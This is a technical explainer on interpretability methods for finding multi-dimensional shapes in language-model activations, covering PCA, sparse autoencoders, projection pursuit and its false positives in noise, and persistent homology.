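# Automated Detection of Multi-Dimensional Structure in Neural Network Activations

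## Activations as point clouds, and what "four dimensions or more" means

Automated detection of multi-dimensional structure is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network computes with long lists of numbers, and inputs that share a topic often produce lists that fall along a recognisable shape. For instance, the days of the week may fall around a ring, and the years of a century along a bent line. Researchers usually find such shapes by plotting two or three dimensions at a time. Automated methods use an algorithm instead. It is harder to say whether an algorithm can also find shapes that need four dimensions or more, which no plot can show in full. The answer depends partly on what counts as a dimension.

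### Points in a space nobody can draw

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. If we treat the entries as coordinates, each activation is a point, and the activations from a few thousand sentences form a cloud.

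A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, together with the part of activation space used to represent it. In the simplest account, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic use in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), each feature is a direction. For example, "is in French" might be one direction and "mentions a dog" another, and the network would represent a French sentence about a dog as the sum of the two.

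The same paper popularised the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first is on, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. If both are on, they cancel out and are misread as both off. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs on average. Three features can share a plane in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Reading the values back requires a nonlinear step, because a weighted sum recovers only half of each feature's variance in the two-feature case, however rare the features are.

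Nothing in this requires a feature to be a single arrow. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that the earlier definition had run together, that features are one-dimensional and that features add. He thinks the adding is what matters. A feature can fill a plane, or trace a curve through several dimensions, and still add to the others. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the general case as

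x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η

where zᵢ is the value of one concept (a date, a hue), φᵢ maps that value to a point on the concept's own shape, and η is everything else in the activation. The usual word for such a shape is manifold, meaning a smooth and possibly curved surface of any dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

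For anyone hunting shapes, the sum is the main nuisance. Suppose a model puts the weekday on one ring and the time of year on another, in perpendicular planes. A date has both, so its activation is

(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b)

with a for the position in the week and b for the position in the year. Let both angles be uniform and independent. The cloud then covers a torus, the surface that a doughnut also has, except that this one sits in four dimensions and needs no bending.

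### PCA and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. If you plot people's heights against their arm spans, the points form a long, narrow cloud; the first component runs along its length and the second across its width. Formally, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing variance. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a methods paper for biologists, states that PCA works well only when the first few components hold most of the variance.

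The torus does not meet that condition at all. Each of its four coordinates has mean zero and variance 1/2, and every pair has covariance zero, so the variance is 1/2 along every direction in the four-dimensional space. PCA therefore has no basis for ranking directions. On a finite sample it still returns an ordered list of components, but sampling noise determines the order and therefore what a person sees when plotting the top components. The first and second coordinates show a ring, the first and third show a filled square, and the first three together show a hollow tube.

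Every three-dimensional projection gives only a partial view of the torus. Projecting from four dimensions to three collapses one direction, which can be split into a component in each ring's plane. Any short enough step in a plane is a chord of that plane's ring, and if a component is zero, the position on that ring doesn't change. A short step along the collapsed direction therefore joins two different points of the torus, and the projection puts both on the same spot. A doughnut has no such overlap, but turning the four-dimensional torus into a doughnut requires bending, which a projection cannot do.

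The other standard tool tries to undo the sum. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract features from a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind language models. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, training minimises

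‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW)

The rows of D are the dictionary's directions, or atoms. The vector z holds the weight on each atom, W computes those weights from the activation, and ReLU sets negative weights to zero. R penalises the use of many atoms at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tried this on points from a single circle in a plane. With two atoms, the SAE needed both for every point. With ten, the atoms spread around the circle and only some were active on any one point. The reconstruction is good, but the circle now appears as ten dictionary entries, and someone who inspects them one at a time will not learn that there is a circle.

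### Two ways to count dimensions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a shape. Span dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the shape. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because one angle is enough to locate a point on it, and span dimension two. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension two (latitude and longitude) and span dimension three.

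The gap between a point cloud's intrinsic dimension and the number of dimensions it spans can be much wider. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last break. A count is one number, so the intrinsic dimension is one. They averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Capturing 95% of the variance took six components. The averages look like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, had scored an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. From that score alone, one could easily have concluded that the count lies along a straight line.

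A network might use six dimensions to represent one number because later layers read activations largely through weighted sums. If the counts lie along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily, so it cannot peak at a count of 70. If they lie on the parabola (z, z²), where z is the count, a weighted sum can peak there, since −(z − 70)² is a weighted sum of z and z² plus a constant. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) extends this argument to a curve through p + 2 dimensions, which makes every polynomial of degree p readable in this way. Using 150 perpendicular directions would keep all the counts apart, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that this would be wasteful. By this reasoning, a span dimension of four or more should be quite ordinary, even for very simple concepts.

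Modell lists time, geographic space, colour and a three-axis model of emotion as examples of continuous concepts, and none of them has an intrinsic dimension above three. A simplex with five vertices has an intrinsic dimension of four. If a network holds a probability for each of five possibilities, the probabilities sum to one, so any four of them determine the fifth and the activations can fill a flat four-dimensional shape.

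| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Character-count curve | 1 | 6 (for 95% of the variance) |
| Filled simplex, five vertices | 4 | 4 |
| Torus (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b) | 2 | 4 |

These counts leave out intensity, which is how strongly a feature is present. In Olah's account, a weaker presence pulls the whole shape towards zero, which can turn a ring into a cone and raise both counts by one. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of their weekday data was mostly intensity, and that the ring appeared in the second and third. Modell and colleagues remove the effect by scaling every activation to length one. Two papers can therefore report different dimensions for the same feature if only one of them counts intensity.

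### One feature or two?

Neither count settles whether the torus is one feature or two. For that Engels and colleagues have a definition. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, u and v, such that at least one of these holds:

- The two groups are statistically independent: p(u, v) = p(u) p(v). The feature is then separable.
- On a share w of the inputs v is exactly zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest: p(u, v) = w p(u) δ(v) + (1 − w) q(u, v), where δ(v) puts all its weight on v = 0 and q describes the remaining inputs. The feature is then a mixture.

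A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

They exclude separable features because two facts can occur together without being about the same thing, as in their example of the latitude and longitude of a place name. They exclude mixtures because a set of alternatives can span many dimensions even though each input uses at most one of them. Their example is the breed of a dog. If every breed has its own direction and each dog has one breed, the points sit at the corners of a simplex, with no points in between.

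A circle meets the definition because, in any orientation, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two values for the other, and no straight line touches more than two of its points. The torus does not meet it, because its two angles are independent by construction. Under the definition, the torus is two circular features added together, although topologically it is one connected surface, and a method that counts holes (the counts are the Betti numbers) will treat it as a single object.

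Two clouds related to the torus illustrate the definition. In one of their synthetic datasets, Engels and colleagues placed every point on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, never on both. That cloud is also reducible, but as a mixture, and its intrinsic dimension is one. Setting b = 2a on the torus, so that one angle determines the position on both rings, gives a closed curve with intrinsic dimension one and span dimension four. The curve is irreducible because no split makes its parts independent and no flat slice holds more than a few isolated points, so it is a single feature that needs four dimensions. PCA cannot distinguish the three clouds because each varies equally in every direction. Plots of coordinates 1–2 and 3–4 also show the same two perfect rings for the curve and the torus. The difference appears only in plots that take one coordinate from each pair. For example,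 coordinates 1 and 3 trace a parabola for the curve but fill a square for the torus.

The definition has two awkward points. First, it depends on the data as much as on the network. If the weekday-and-season model is given a corpus in which Sundays turn up mostly in December, the same torus is no longer separable. The latitude and longitude of towns are not quite independent either, because few towns lie in the Atlantic. Second, taken literally, the definition rules out the standard example of an irreducible feature. If the seven weekdays were seven exact points on a ring and all days were equally common, a line through two of them would hold 2/7 of the data, which is enough to make the feature a mixture. The problem is much worse, though not different in kind, for the five corners of a simplex, because one flat slice holds four of them.

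Engels and colleagues therefore relax both conditions. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between u and v over all rotations, so zero means fully separable. Their ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin slab whose thickness is set by ε. A low mixture index and a high separability index together suggest an irreducible feature. They implemented both indices only for two-dimensional distributions, so a four-dimensional candidate is scored one plane at a time.

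Olah would look for continuity instead. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, he counts that as some evidence for one continuous feature and against several separate directions that occur together.

### What "beyond visual inspection" can mean

Claims to have gone beyond the eye rest on three different standards:

1. The algorithm finds, in more data than anyone could look through, shapes that a person would recognise in the right plot.
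2. The algorithm finds shapes that no two- or three-dimensional plot shows.
3. An experiment shows that the network uses the shape.

Finding the right plot can take most of the effort. Engels and colleagues inspected by eye about 500 of the 1,000 groups of atoms they had formed for GPT-2. In another experiment, they asked Mistral 7B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Plain PCA did not show how the model represented the answer, because the day and the number in the question interfered. After they subtracted what the day and the number explained, the answers formed a clear circle.

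Deciding when plots cannot show a shape is harder. Modell and colleagues replotted the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B and found that the two-component view had hidden a weave through the third component, but that weave still fits in a three-dimensional plot. Olah warns that whatever lies beyond a clean early projection may look like noise and yet be essential to the geometry. The character-count curve is a better candidate because one plot shows its helix and another its twist, though a patient reader could piece together much of the curve from the two. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, all the one-dimensional projections of a distribution together determine it, so in principle a reader could always reconstruct the shape from its projections. A sensible version of this standard therefore has to be about single plots, or the few that someone would think to draw.

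Structure that is visible in the activations may not be used by the network. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first requires only that some decoder can read the feature from the activation. Claims become causal only at the fifth, where changing the feature must change the model's behaviour by the claimed route. Irreducibility doesn't show that the network uses a feature, because its definition is purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Gurnee and colleagues did run the causal test. Within the six-dimensional subspace, they replaced the average activation for one character count with the average for another, and this changed the model's prediction of whether to break the line. Deleting the subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. However, they found the curve by averaging activations at each value of a count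 they already knew how to compute.

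## What people can see in projections, and programs that do the looking

A researcher without a known quantity to average over has to choose which plots to draw. A GPT-2 small activation has 768 coordinates, so there are 294,528 possible scatterplots of one coordinate against another. Mistral 7B has 4,096 coordinates, which gives about 8.4 million. Many more plots are possible because a plot can use any two perpendicular directions, and features need not line up with the coordinate axes.

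Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* gives a ten-dimensional example small enough to check by eye. He took two well-separated clusters in a plane, added eight coordinates of Gaussian noise, and rotated the result at random. The clusters don't show up in any of the 45 pairwise scatterplots or in a plot of the top two principal components, but projecting the data onto the original plane shows them clearly.

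### Why most views look like noise

In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, so a histogram along a random direction usually shows a bell curve and a scatterplot on a random plane usually shows a round blob. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extends these to projections onto several dimensions, such as scatterplots.

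The conditions concern two points, X and X̃, drawn independently from the data in q dimensions. As q grows, they require

‖X‖²/q → 1 and X·X̃/q → 0

In words, all points have nearly the same length and any two are nearly perpendicular. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem holds because of how individual points project. When a data point of length √q is projected onto a random direction, its position is approximately a draw from a standard Gaussian. A second point of the same length, perpendicular to the first, lands almost independently of it. If nearly all pairs of points land almost independently, the projected dataset resembles a set of independent Gaussian draws, and its histogram is a bell curve whatever shape the cloud has. If the points differ in length,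 the long ones scatter more widely than the short ones, and the histogram is a mixture of Gaussians. This mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian, which a viewer could easily mistake for structure.

Activations do not always meet the theorem's conditions. In an example from Dümbgen and Zerial, they fail if the data have a large common mean or if one direction holds a fixed share of the total variance. Subtracting the mean fixes the first problem, and PCA will find a direction that dominates the variance. The theorem matters for weaker structure.

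Suppose a ring occupies two of 768 dimensions and Gaussian noise of the same variance fills the other 766. On average, 2/768 of a random direction's squared length, or 0.26%, lies in the ring's plane. The chance that at least a tenth lies there is 0.9³⁸³, or about 3 in 10¹⁸. For a shape that spans four dimensions, the chance rises to about 1 in 10¹⁶, which is still too small for randomly chosen plots to be useful. Dümbgen and Zerial therefore warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian.

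Daniel Asimov's grand tour (1985) replaces the single plot with an animation in which the plane of projection turns smoothly, along a path that eventually passes close to every possible plane. Specifying a plane in four dimensions takes four numbers, so a tour of the torus would show the revealing views fairly soon. In 768 dimensions it takes 1,532 numbers, and the tour would show round blobs for longer than anyone could watch.

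### Searching for the unusual view

If nearly all views are Gaussian, a non-Gaussian view deserves attention. This is the idea behind projection pursuit, which Kruskal suggested and Friedman and Tukey first implemented in 1974. The analyst defines an index that scores how interesting a projection is, and a numerical optimiser searches for the projection with the best score.

Stuetzle points out that PCA fits this description, with variance as the index. He prefers to rescale the data to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, so that variance doesn't determine the result, and then score how far a projection departs from a Gaussian. On his ten-dimensional example, an index that scores projections higher when their centre is empty recovers the two clusters. He also describes a dataset of six measurements on each of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes. PCA separated the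 genuine notes from the forged ones. Projection pursuit, without the labels, suggested that the forgeries fell into two groups.

The torus of the previous section, whose directions PCA could not rank, shows what such an index can add. Take excess kurtosis as the index, which is the average fourth power of the standardised values minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and negative for flat or two-humped distributions. A direction that takes a share r of its squared length from the first ring's plane, and the rest from the second's, has excess kurtosis

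−1.5 (r² + (1 − r)²)

The projection's excess kurtosis is lowest, at −1.5, when the direction lies in one ring's plane, and it rises to −0.75 halfway between the planes. Minimising kurtosis therefore recovers the two rings.

It doesn't distinguish the torus from the closed curve with b = 2a, because the same formula holds for both. Skewness does, since it is zero for the torus in every direction and reaches about 0.82 for the curve. The choice of index limits what a search can find, and someone who does not know the shape in advance has little basis for choosing one.

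Wilkinson, Anand and Grossman (2005), in *Graph-Theoretic Scagnostics*, instead scored the shape of finished scatterplots. Their program connects the points with the shortest possible tree and draws outlines around them. It then uses the tree and outlines to compute nine scores, including how clumpy, stringy, skinny or convex the plot is. A ring scores low on convexity because an outline that fits the points tightly leaves out the hole. A program can rank all 294,528 coordinate plots of GPT-2 small by these scores. But it ranks only the plots it is given, and in Stuetzle's example none of the 45 coordinate plots showed the clusters.

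Projection pursuit is still used. *Lifting the curse from high-dimensional data* combines it with clustering for biological data and describes the large number of candidate projections as a difficulty.

### Patterns in pure noise

A search over so many views can find apparent structure in data that has none. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies structureless data, a Gaussian cloud with the same variance in every direction, and shows that as the numbers of points and dimensions grow, their ratio determines which projections exist. The examples in the last column use the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B.

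| Dimensions and points | What projections of pure noise can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Far more dimensions than points | Any distribution | 7 weekday averages |
| Similar numbers | Some non-Gaussian distributions, but not all | 5,000 activations |
| Far more points than dimensions | Only Gaussians | 10 million activations |

According to *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021), Pires and Branco showed in 2019 that if the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, one can find a projection that exactly matches any chosen two-dimensional picture, up to stretching and shearing. So few points in so many dimensions normally have no linear relations tying their positions together, so one can choose where each point should land and solve for the projection. This does not contradict Diaconis and Freedman, because their theorem is about most projections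 and this result needs only one.

Projections of concept averages can show structure that the model doesn't represent. In 4,096 dimensions, the average activations for the seven days of the week will form a ring in calendar order on some plane and a ring in alphabetical order on another, even if the model doesn't represent the week at all. A ring on a plane chosen because it shows one therefore isn't evidence until new data also fall on the ring. A ring on the top principal components is better evidence, because PCA chooses directions by variance rather than by how ring-like the projection looks.

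Bickel and colleagues found one exception, when the search can use only a few coordinates at a time. Every projection of the noise is then Gaussian in the limit. This restriction would suit a network whose features each used only a few coordinates, but given superposition, there is little reason to expect that of raw activations.

More data reduce sampling error, but a plot found by searching needs many more points than one chosen at random. Dümbgen and Zerial measure a plot's sampling error as the largest error, over all lines, in the share of points on one side of the line. With n points in q dimensions, their bound on the expected error is proportional to √(2/n) for a random two-dimensional plot and to √(q/n) for the worst plot, which is the one a search looks for. For 10,000 activations from GPT-2 small, which have 768 dimensions, the two square roots are 0.014 and 0.28.

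A misleading view may exist even if no practical program can find it. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) derives outer bounds on what projections of Gaussian noise can look like when the numbers of points and dimensions are similar. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines exactly which one-dimensional views can be reached by algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data, a large class that includes many gradient-based methods.

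In the simplest version of their result, which ignores the signs of the projected values, the reachable views correspond to a random walk X(t) that starts at zero and stops at time 1. If the step size σₜ stays at 1, the endpoint has a standard Gaussian distribution. The algorithm can produce other distributions only as far as the step size can vary, under the constraint

E[(σₜ − 1)²] ≤ 1/α

at every time t, where α is the number of points per dimension. At one point per dimension, σₜ may typically stray from 1 by as much as 1, and a wide range of shapes is reachable. At a thousand points per dimension it may stray by about 0.03, and almost nothing but a Gaussian is. Huang and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a view suggests real structure if it lies outside the reachable set. So far this gives a standard for histograms against Gaussian noise, and raw activations are rarely that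 featureless.

Noise can also score better than a real signal. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a search for the direction of lowest kurtosis in data where a small subspace holds the signal and every other direction is Gaussian noise. Excess kurtosis cannot fall below −2, the value when half the points land on one spot and half on another. They proved that with an even number of points n and at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some pure-noise direction reaches −2, while no direction in a signal subspace of n − 2 or fewer dimensions does. A perfect optimiser would therefore return two perfectly separated but meaningless clusters instead of the real ones. False minima also appear with fewer noise dimensions, and they get deeper as more are added.

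Holding back half the data exposes a false direction, because its kurtosis returns to about zero on fresh points, but it does not help find the true one. Restricting the search to the signal subspace does help, and it loses nothing if the signal has negative kurtosis, because mixing in noise only moves the score towards zero. If the kurtosis in that subspace is positive, the lowest score lies in the noise, so searching for the lowest kurtosis is unsuitable.

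With activations nobody knows the signal subspace beforehand, and the obvious move is to estimate it with PCA. Grozavescu and Girolami compared the cost of the two steps for two equal Gaussian clusters. Write ς for the strength with which the difference between the clusters shows up in the data, p for the total number of dimensions, and d for the number searched. For weak signals, their sufficient conditions on the number of points grow as

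p/ς⁴ for PCA to find the subspace, and d/ς⁸ for kurtosis to find the direction inside it.

Halving the strength multiplies the required data by 16 for the PCA step and by 256 for the kurtosis step. In the paper's simulations with 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 points, PCA needed a strength of 2.20, while a kurtosis search that already had the correct subspace needed 0.92. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 points, PCA needed the lower strength, 0.22 compared with 0.49 for the kurtosis search.

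The formulas are only a rough guide. The strength that the kurtosis search needed grew as d to the power 0.325, well above the predicted 0.125. PCA can also pick out a stronger direction unrelated to the clusters. A language model will have many such directions, because each activation is a sum of so many features.

### What viewers agree on

A person still has to judge the promising plots that a program finds, and researchers in data visualisation have tested how well formulas can predict that judgement. *Data-driven Evaluation of Visual Quality Measures* (Sedlmair and Aupetit, 2015) compared 15 measures of class separation with human judgements of several hundred scatterplots in which colour marked the classes. The measure that best matched those judgements was very simple. It was the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other.

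An unlabelled search has to judge scatterplots without coloured points to mark the groups. *ClustMe* (Abbas, Aupetit and colleagues, 2019) showed 34 people 1,000 plain scatterplots, each generated from two Gaussian clusters with varying overlap, size and shape, and asked whether they saw one cluster or more than one. Its measure uses the statistical rule for merging clusters that best matched their answers. In a second study, 31 people compared 435 pairs of plots, and the measure agreed with their judgements better than four competitors did, including the clumpiness score from scagnostics. The measure applies only to clusters, and neither study asked viewers about rings or twisted curves, which are the shapes of most interest in activations.

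The lineup protocol, which Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed in 2009, uses a viewer's choice as a statistical test. The viewer gets 20 plots, one of the real data and 19 of null data (data built without the structure in question), and has to pick the odd one out. If the real plot is no different from the rest, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, and the chance that at least two of three viewers with separate lineups pick it is about 0.7%. If the real plot came out of a search, every null dataset has to go through the same search first. Otherwise the test compares the most striking of many views with 19 ordinary ones, and the viewer will spot the difference even if all 20 datasets are noise.

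### A classifier in place of the viewer

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, also automated the judging. They wanted to sort a neural network's test inputs into meaningful groups, and had to choose among many combinations of dimension reduction and clustering. For each combination, they trained a separate network to predict each input's cluster from the original input. They scored each combination by its network's accuracy on the pair of clusters it separated least accurately, and kept the combination with the highest score. They describe this network as an approximation of a human evaluator, although they trained it on cluster labels, not human ratings.

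De Vita and colleagues recruited 80 people to check the approximation. For each of 15 pairs of clusters, participants saw 15 example images from each cluster and then sorted 20 new images between the two. On handwritten digits, people sorted 67% correctly on average, and the network's accuracy was 92%. Pairs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the network too, with a correlation of 0.74. On small colour photographs, the accuracies were 62% and 86%, and the correlation fell to 0.35 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The researchers suggest that people and networks may have relied on different features in the photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the network had learned from the full training set.

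That disagreement is not necessarily bad news for anyone hoping to get beyond what people can see. A bigger worry is that the score can be high when there are no clusters. A classifier will quickly learn which half of a round, featureless cloud a new point belongs to. The photograph results give some reason to suspect this problem. The winning map had a worst-pair accuracy of 92%, but its silhouette score was only 0.023. That score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. De Vita and colleagues distrust such scores because the scores assume clusters of a certain shape, but cuts through a continuous cloud would be expected to give a value that close to zero.

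They applied the method to images, sound, news articles and other inputs, but deliberately left out activations so that the map would not depend on how well a particular model had been trained.

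## Persistent homology: how it finds holes and when noise hides them

Projection pursuit has to search for a good view of the data, scoring one at a time. Persistent homology doesn't need a view because it works from the distances between points in the full activation space. It uses them to count the holes in the point cloud, in as many dimensions as computing resources allow. In principle, this makes it well suited to shapes that no plot can show. However, the distances become less informative about the shape as more noisy dimensions contribute to them.

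### Growing a distance threshold

A finite set of points has gaps but no holes. Persistent homology turns the gaps into holes by building a solid object on the points and letting it grow. The usual object is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which needs nothing but a table of pairwise distances:

1. Start with a threshold r of zero, so that every point stands alone.
2. Draw an edge between two points once they are no more than r apart.
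3. Fill in every group of points that all have edges to one another. Three points give a solid triangle, four a solid tetrahedron, and K points a simplex with K corners.
4. Keep raising r. Record the threshold at which each hole appears (its birth) and the threshold at which simplices have filled it (its death).

A hole's persistence is its death minus its birth. A persistence diagram plots each hole with its birth on one axis and its death on the other, so short-lived holes lie close to the diagonal.

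For example, if the data points are the four corners of a unit square, the four sides appear at r = 1 and enclose an empty square, so the loop's birth is 1. When r reaches √2, the length of the diagonals, edges connect every pair of corners, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. Its persistence is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

A program reaches this answer by adding the simplices one at a time, and each new one either creates a hole or removes one. In the square with corners A, B, C and D, the sides AB, BC and CD each connect two separate pieces. DA connects corners that already belong to the same piece, so it closes a loop. At √2, the two diagonals close two more loops, and three of the four triangles fill the three loops. The fourth triangle completes a hollow tetrahedron, which the four-cornered simplex fills, also at √2. Of these holes, only the loop that DA closed has different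 values for birth and death.

The square can be extended to make higher-dimensional holes. Its corners are the ends of two perpendicular lines that cross in the middle. Three such lines have six ends, which form the corners of an octahedron and enclose a void, a two-dimensional hole like the inside of a football. Four such lines need four-dimensional space, and their eight ends enclose a three-dimensional hole. If neighbouring ends are 1 apart, opposite ends are √2 apart, so each of these holes has the same birth and death as the loop in the square.

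Because the construction depends only on which pairs are close, it can also record holes that the shape does not have. For example, in a regular octagon with its corners at distance 1 from the centre, every corner has an edge to all the others except the opposite one once r passes 1.85. The eight points in four dimensions have the same pattern of edges, so the algorithm records a three-dimensional hole in a flat figure. This hole is short-lived, since it disappears at r = 2, only 1.08 times the r at which it appeared, compared with 1.41 times for the eight points.

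### What Betti numbers leave out

The Betti numbers of a shape are its counts of holes, listed by dimension.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface of a sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate circles | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Open curve, flat sheet or filled simplex | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With real data, the analyst estimates them by counting the points that lie far from the diagonal of the persistence diagram.

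These counts distinguish the three clouds that PCA could not: the torus, the two circles in perpendicular planes and the closed curve with b = 2a.

But Betti numbers don't measure size, curvature or span dimension. The closed curve winds through four dimensions, yet it has the same Betti numbers as a flat ring. A bigger limitation is that all shapes without holes have the same Betti numbers as a single point. Persistent homology would therefore miss both the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a filled simplex with five corners, even with perfect data, because neither has a hole.

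Different surfaces can also have the same counts. Programs usually compute the counts in a simple number system called a field, often arithmetic modulo 2. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) explains that using any field discards a part of the homology called torsion. Modulo 2, the Klein bottle, a closed surface that needs four dimensions to avoid passing through itself, has one piece, two loops and one void, the same as the torus.

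### What the stability theorem promises

*Persistent Homology* (2025), a tutorial with biological applications, describes the method as very strong on noisy data and attributes this to the stability theorem. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) use a version for Vietoris–Rips complexes that Chazal and colleagues proved in 2014. This version implies that if no pairwise distance changes by more than ε, one can match holes in the old and new persistence diagrams so that no birth or death moves by more than ε. Only holes with persistence of at most 2ε can appear or vanish.

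The bottleneck distance between the diagrams is the largest move in the best matching. It can be small even when a hole has disappeared because, as *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) notes, deleting a hole moves its point by only half the hole's persistence. For example, a dense sample of a circle of radius 1 has a loop that lasts from about 0 to √3, or 1.73, so a bottleneck distance of 0.87 is compatible with the loop having disappeared.

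The theorem does not protect against a single badly placed point. A fifth point at the centre of the unit square, for example, is 0.71 from each corner, so it already has edges to all four when the sides appear at r = 1. Four triangles immediately fill the square, and the loop never has positive persistence. Cases like this are behind the criticism, repeated in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, that outliers can be "deadly" to the method.

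The theorem also doesn't identify which holes matter. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* warns that persistence alone cannot determine whether a hole is noise or scientifically meaningful, and that a hole near the diagonal is not necessarily noise. A small ring that the network uses can have less persistence than an accidental gap in a large, sparse part of the point cloud.

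### Noise in thousands of dimensions

All this assumes that the distances change only a little. In a high-dimensional space they can change a great deal even when each coordinate barely moves. Suppose two points on a shape are δ apart in d dimensions, and every coordinate of each point receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. According to Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, the squared distance between the noisy points then has

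mean δ² + 2σ²d and variance 8σ⁴d + 8σ²δ²

If points on a circle of radius 1 in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Mistral 7B have noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each coordinate, the noise adds 2 × 0.0025 × 4,096, or about 20.5, to every squared distance between points. The circle contributes at most 4, for two opposite points. Typical distances therefore range from about 4.5 to 4.9, compared with 0 to 2 without noise. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because the noise moves each point by about 3.2, more than three times the circle's radius.

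If we ignore random variation, the loop now lasts from about 4.5 to 4.8. Its persistence has fallen from 1.73 to about 0.3, and its death scale is only 1.07 times its birth scale.

Adding the constant 20.5 to every squared distance doesn't change the order in which edges appear, so the same holes form and only their births and deaths shift. The random variation, however, can destroy the loop. In this example the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is still small next to the circle's contribution of 4. If we double the noise to 0.1 per coordinate, the standard deviation rises to about 1.8, and many points on opposite sides of the ring will look closer than points a quarter-turn apart. The standard deviation grows with √d while the circle's contribution stays fixed, so any constant level of noise per coordinate will hide the loop once d is large enough.

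Damrich and colleagues measured how soon it wins. They spaced 1,000 points evenly around a circle of radius 1, rotated the circle into up to 50 dimensions, added Gaussian noise and computed the persistence diagram. If p₁ is the largest persistence and p₂ the second largest, their score for a shape with one loop is

(p₁ − p₂)/p₁

They set the score to zero unless some hole's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. This rule would also reject the loop in the 4,096-dimensional example. In 50 dimensions, far fewer than language models use, the score with ordinary distances fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the method found no persistent loop in about 30 dimensions or more.

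Noise hides the loop differently in low and high dimensions. In a plane, it pushes some points into the middle of the ring, so the hole fills too early, while births hardly change. In 20 dimensions births come later, and in 50 both births and deaths come later, until the true loop can't be distinguished from the false ones. Outliers, by contrast, do less harm in high dimensions. Fifty of them hurt the method in the plane, but 200 made little difference in 50 dimensions because they spread over such a large volume that hardly any landed inside the ring. Methods designed to resist outliers therefore did not solve the high-dimensional problem. One of them, distance-to-measure, failed at a noise level of about 0.15, sooner than ordinary distances did.

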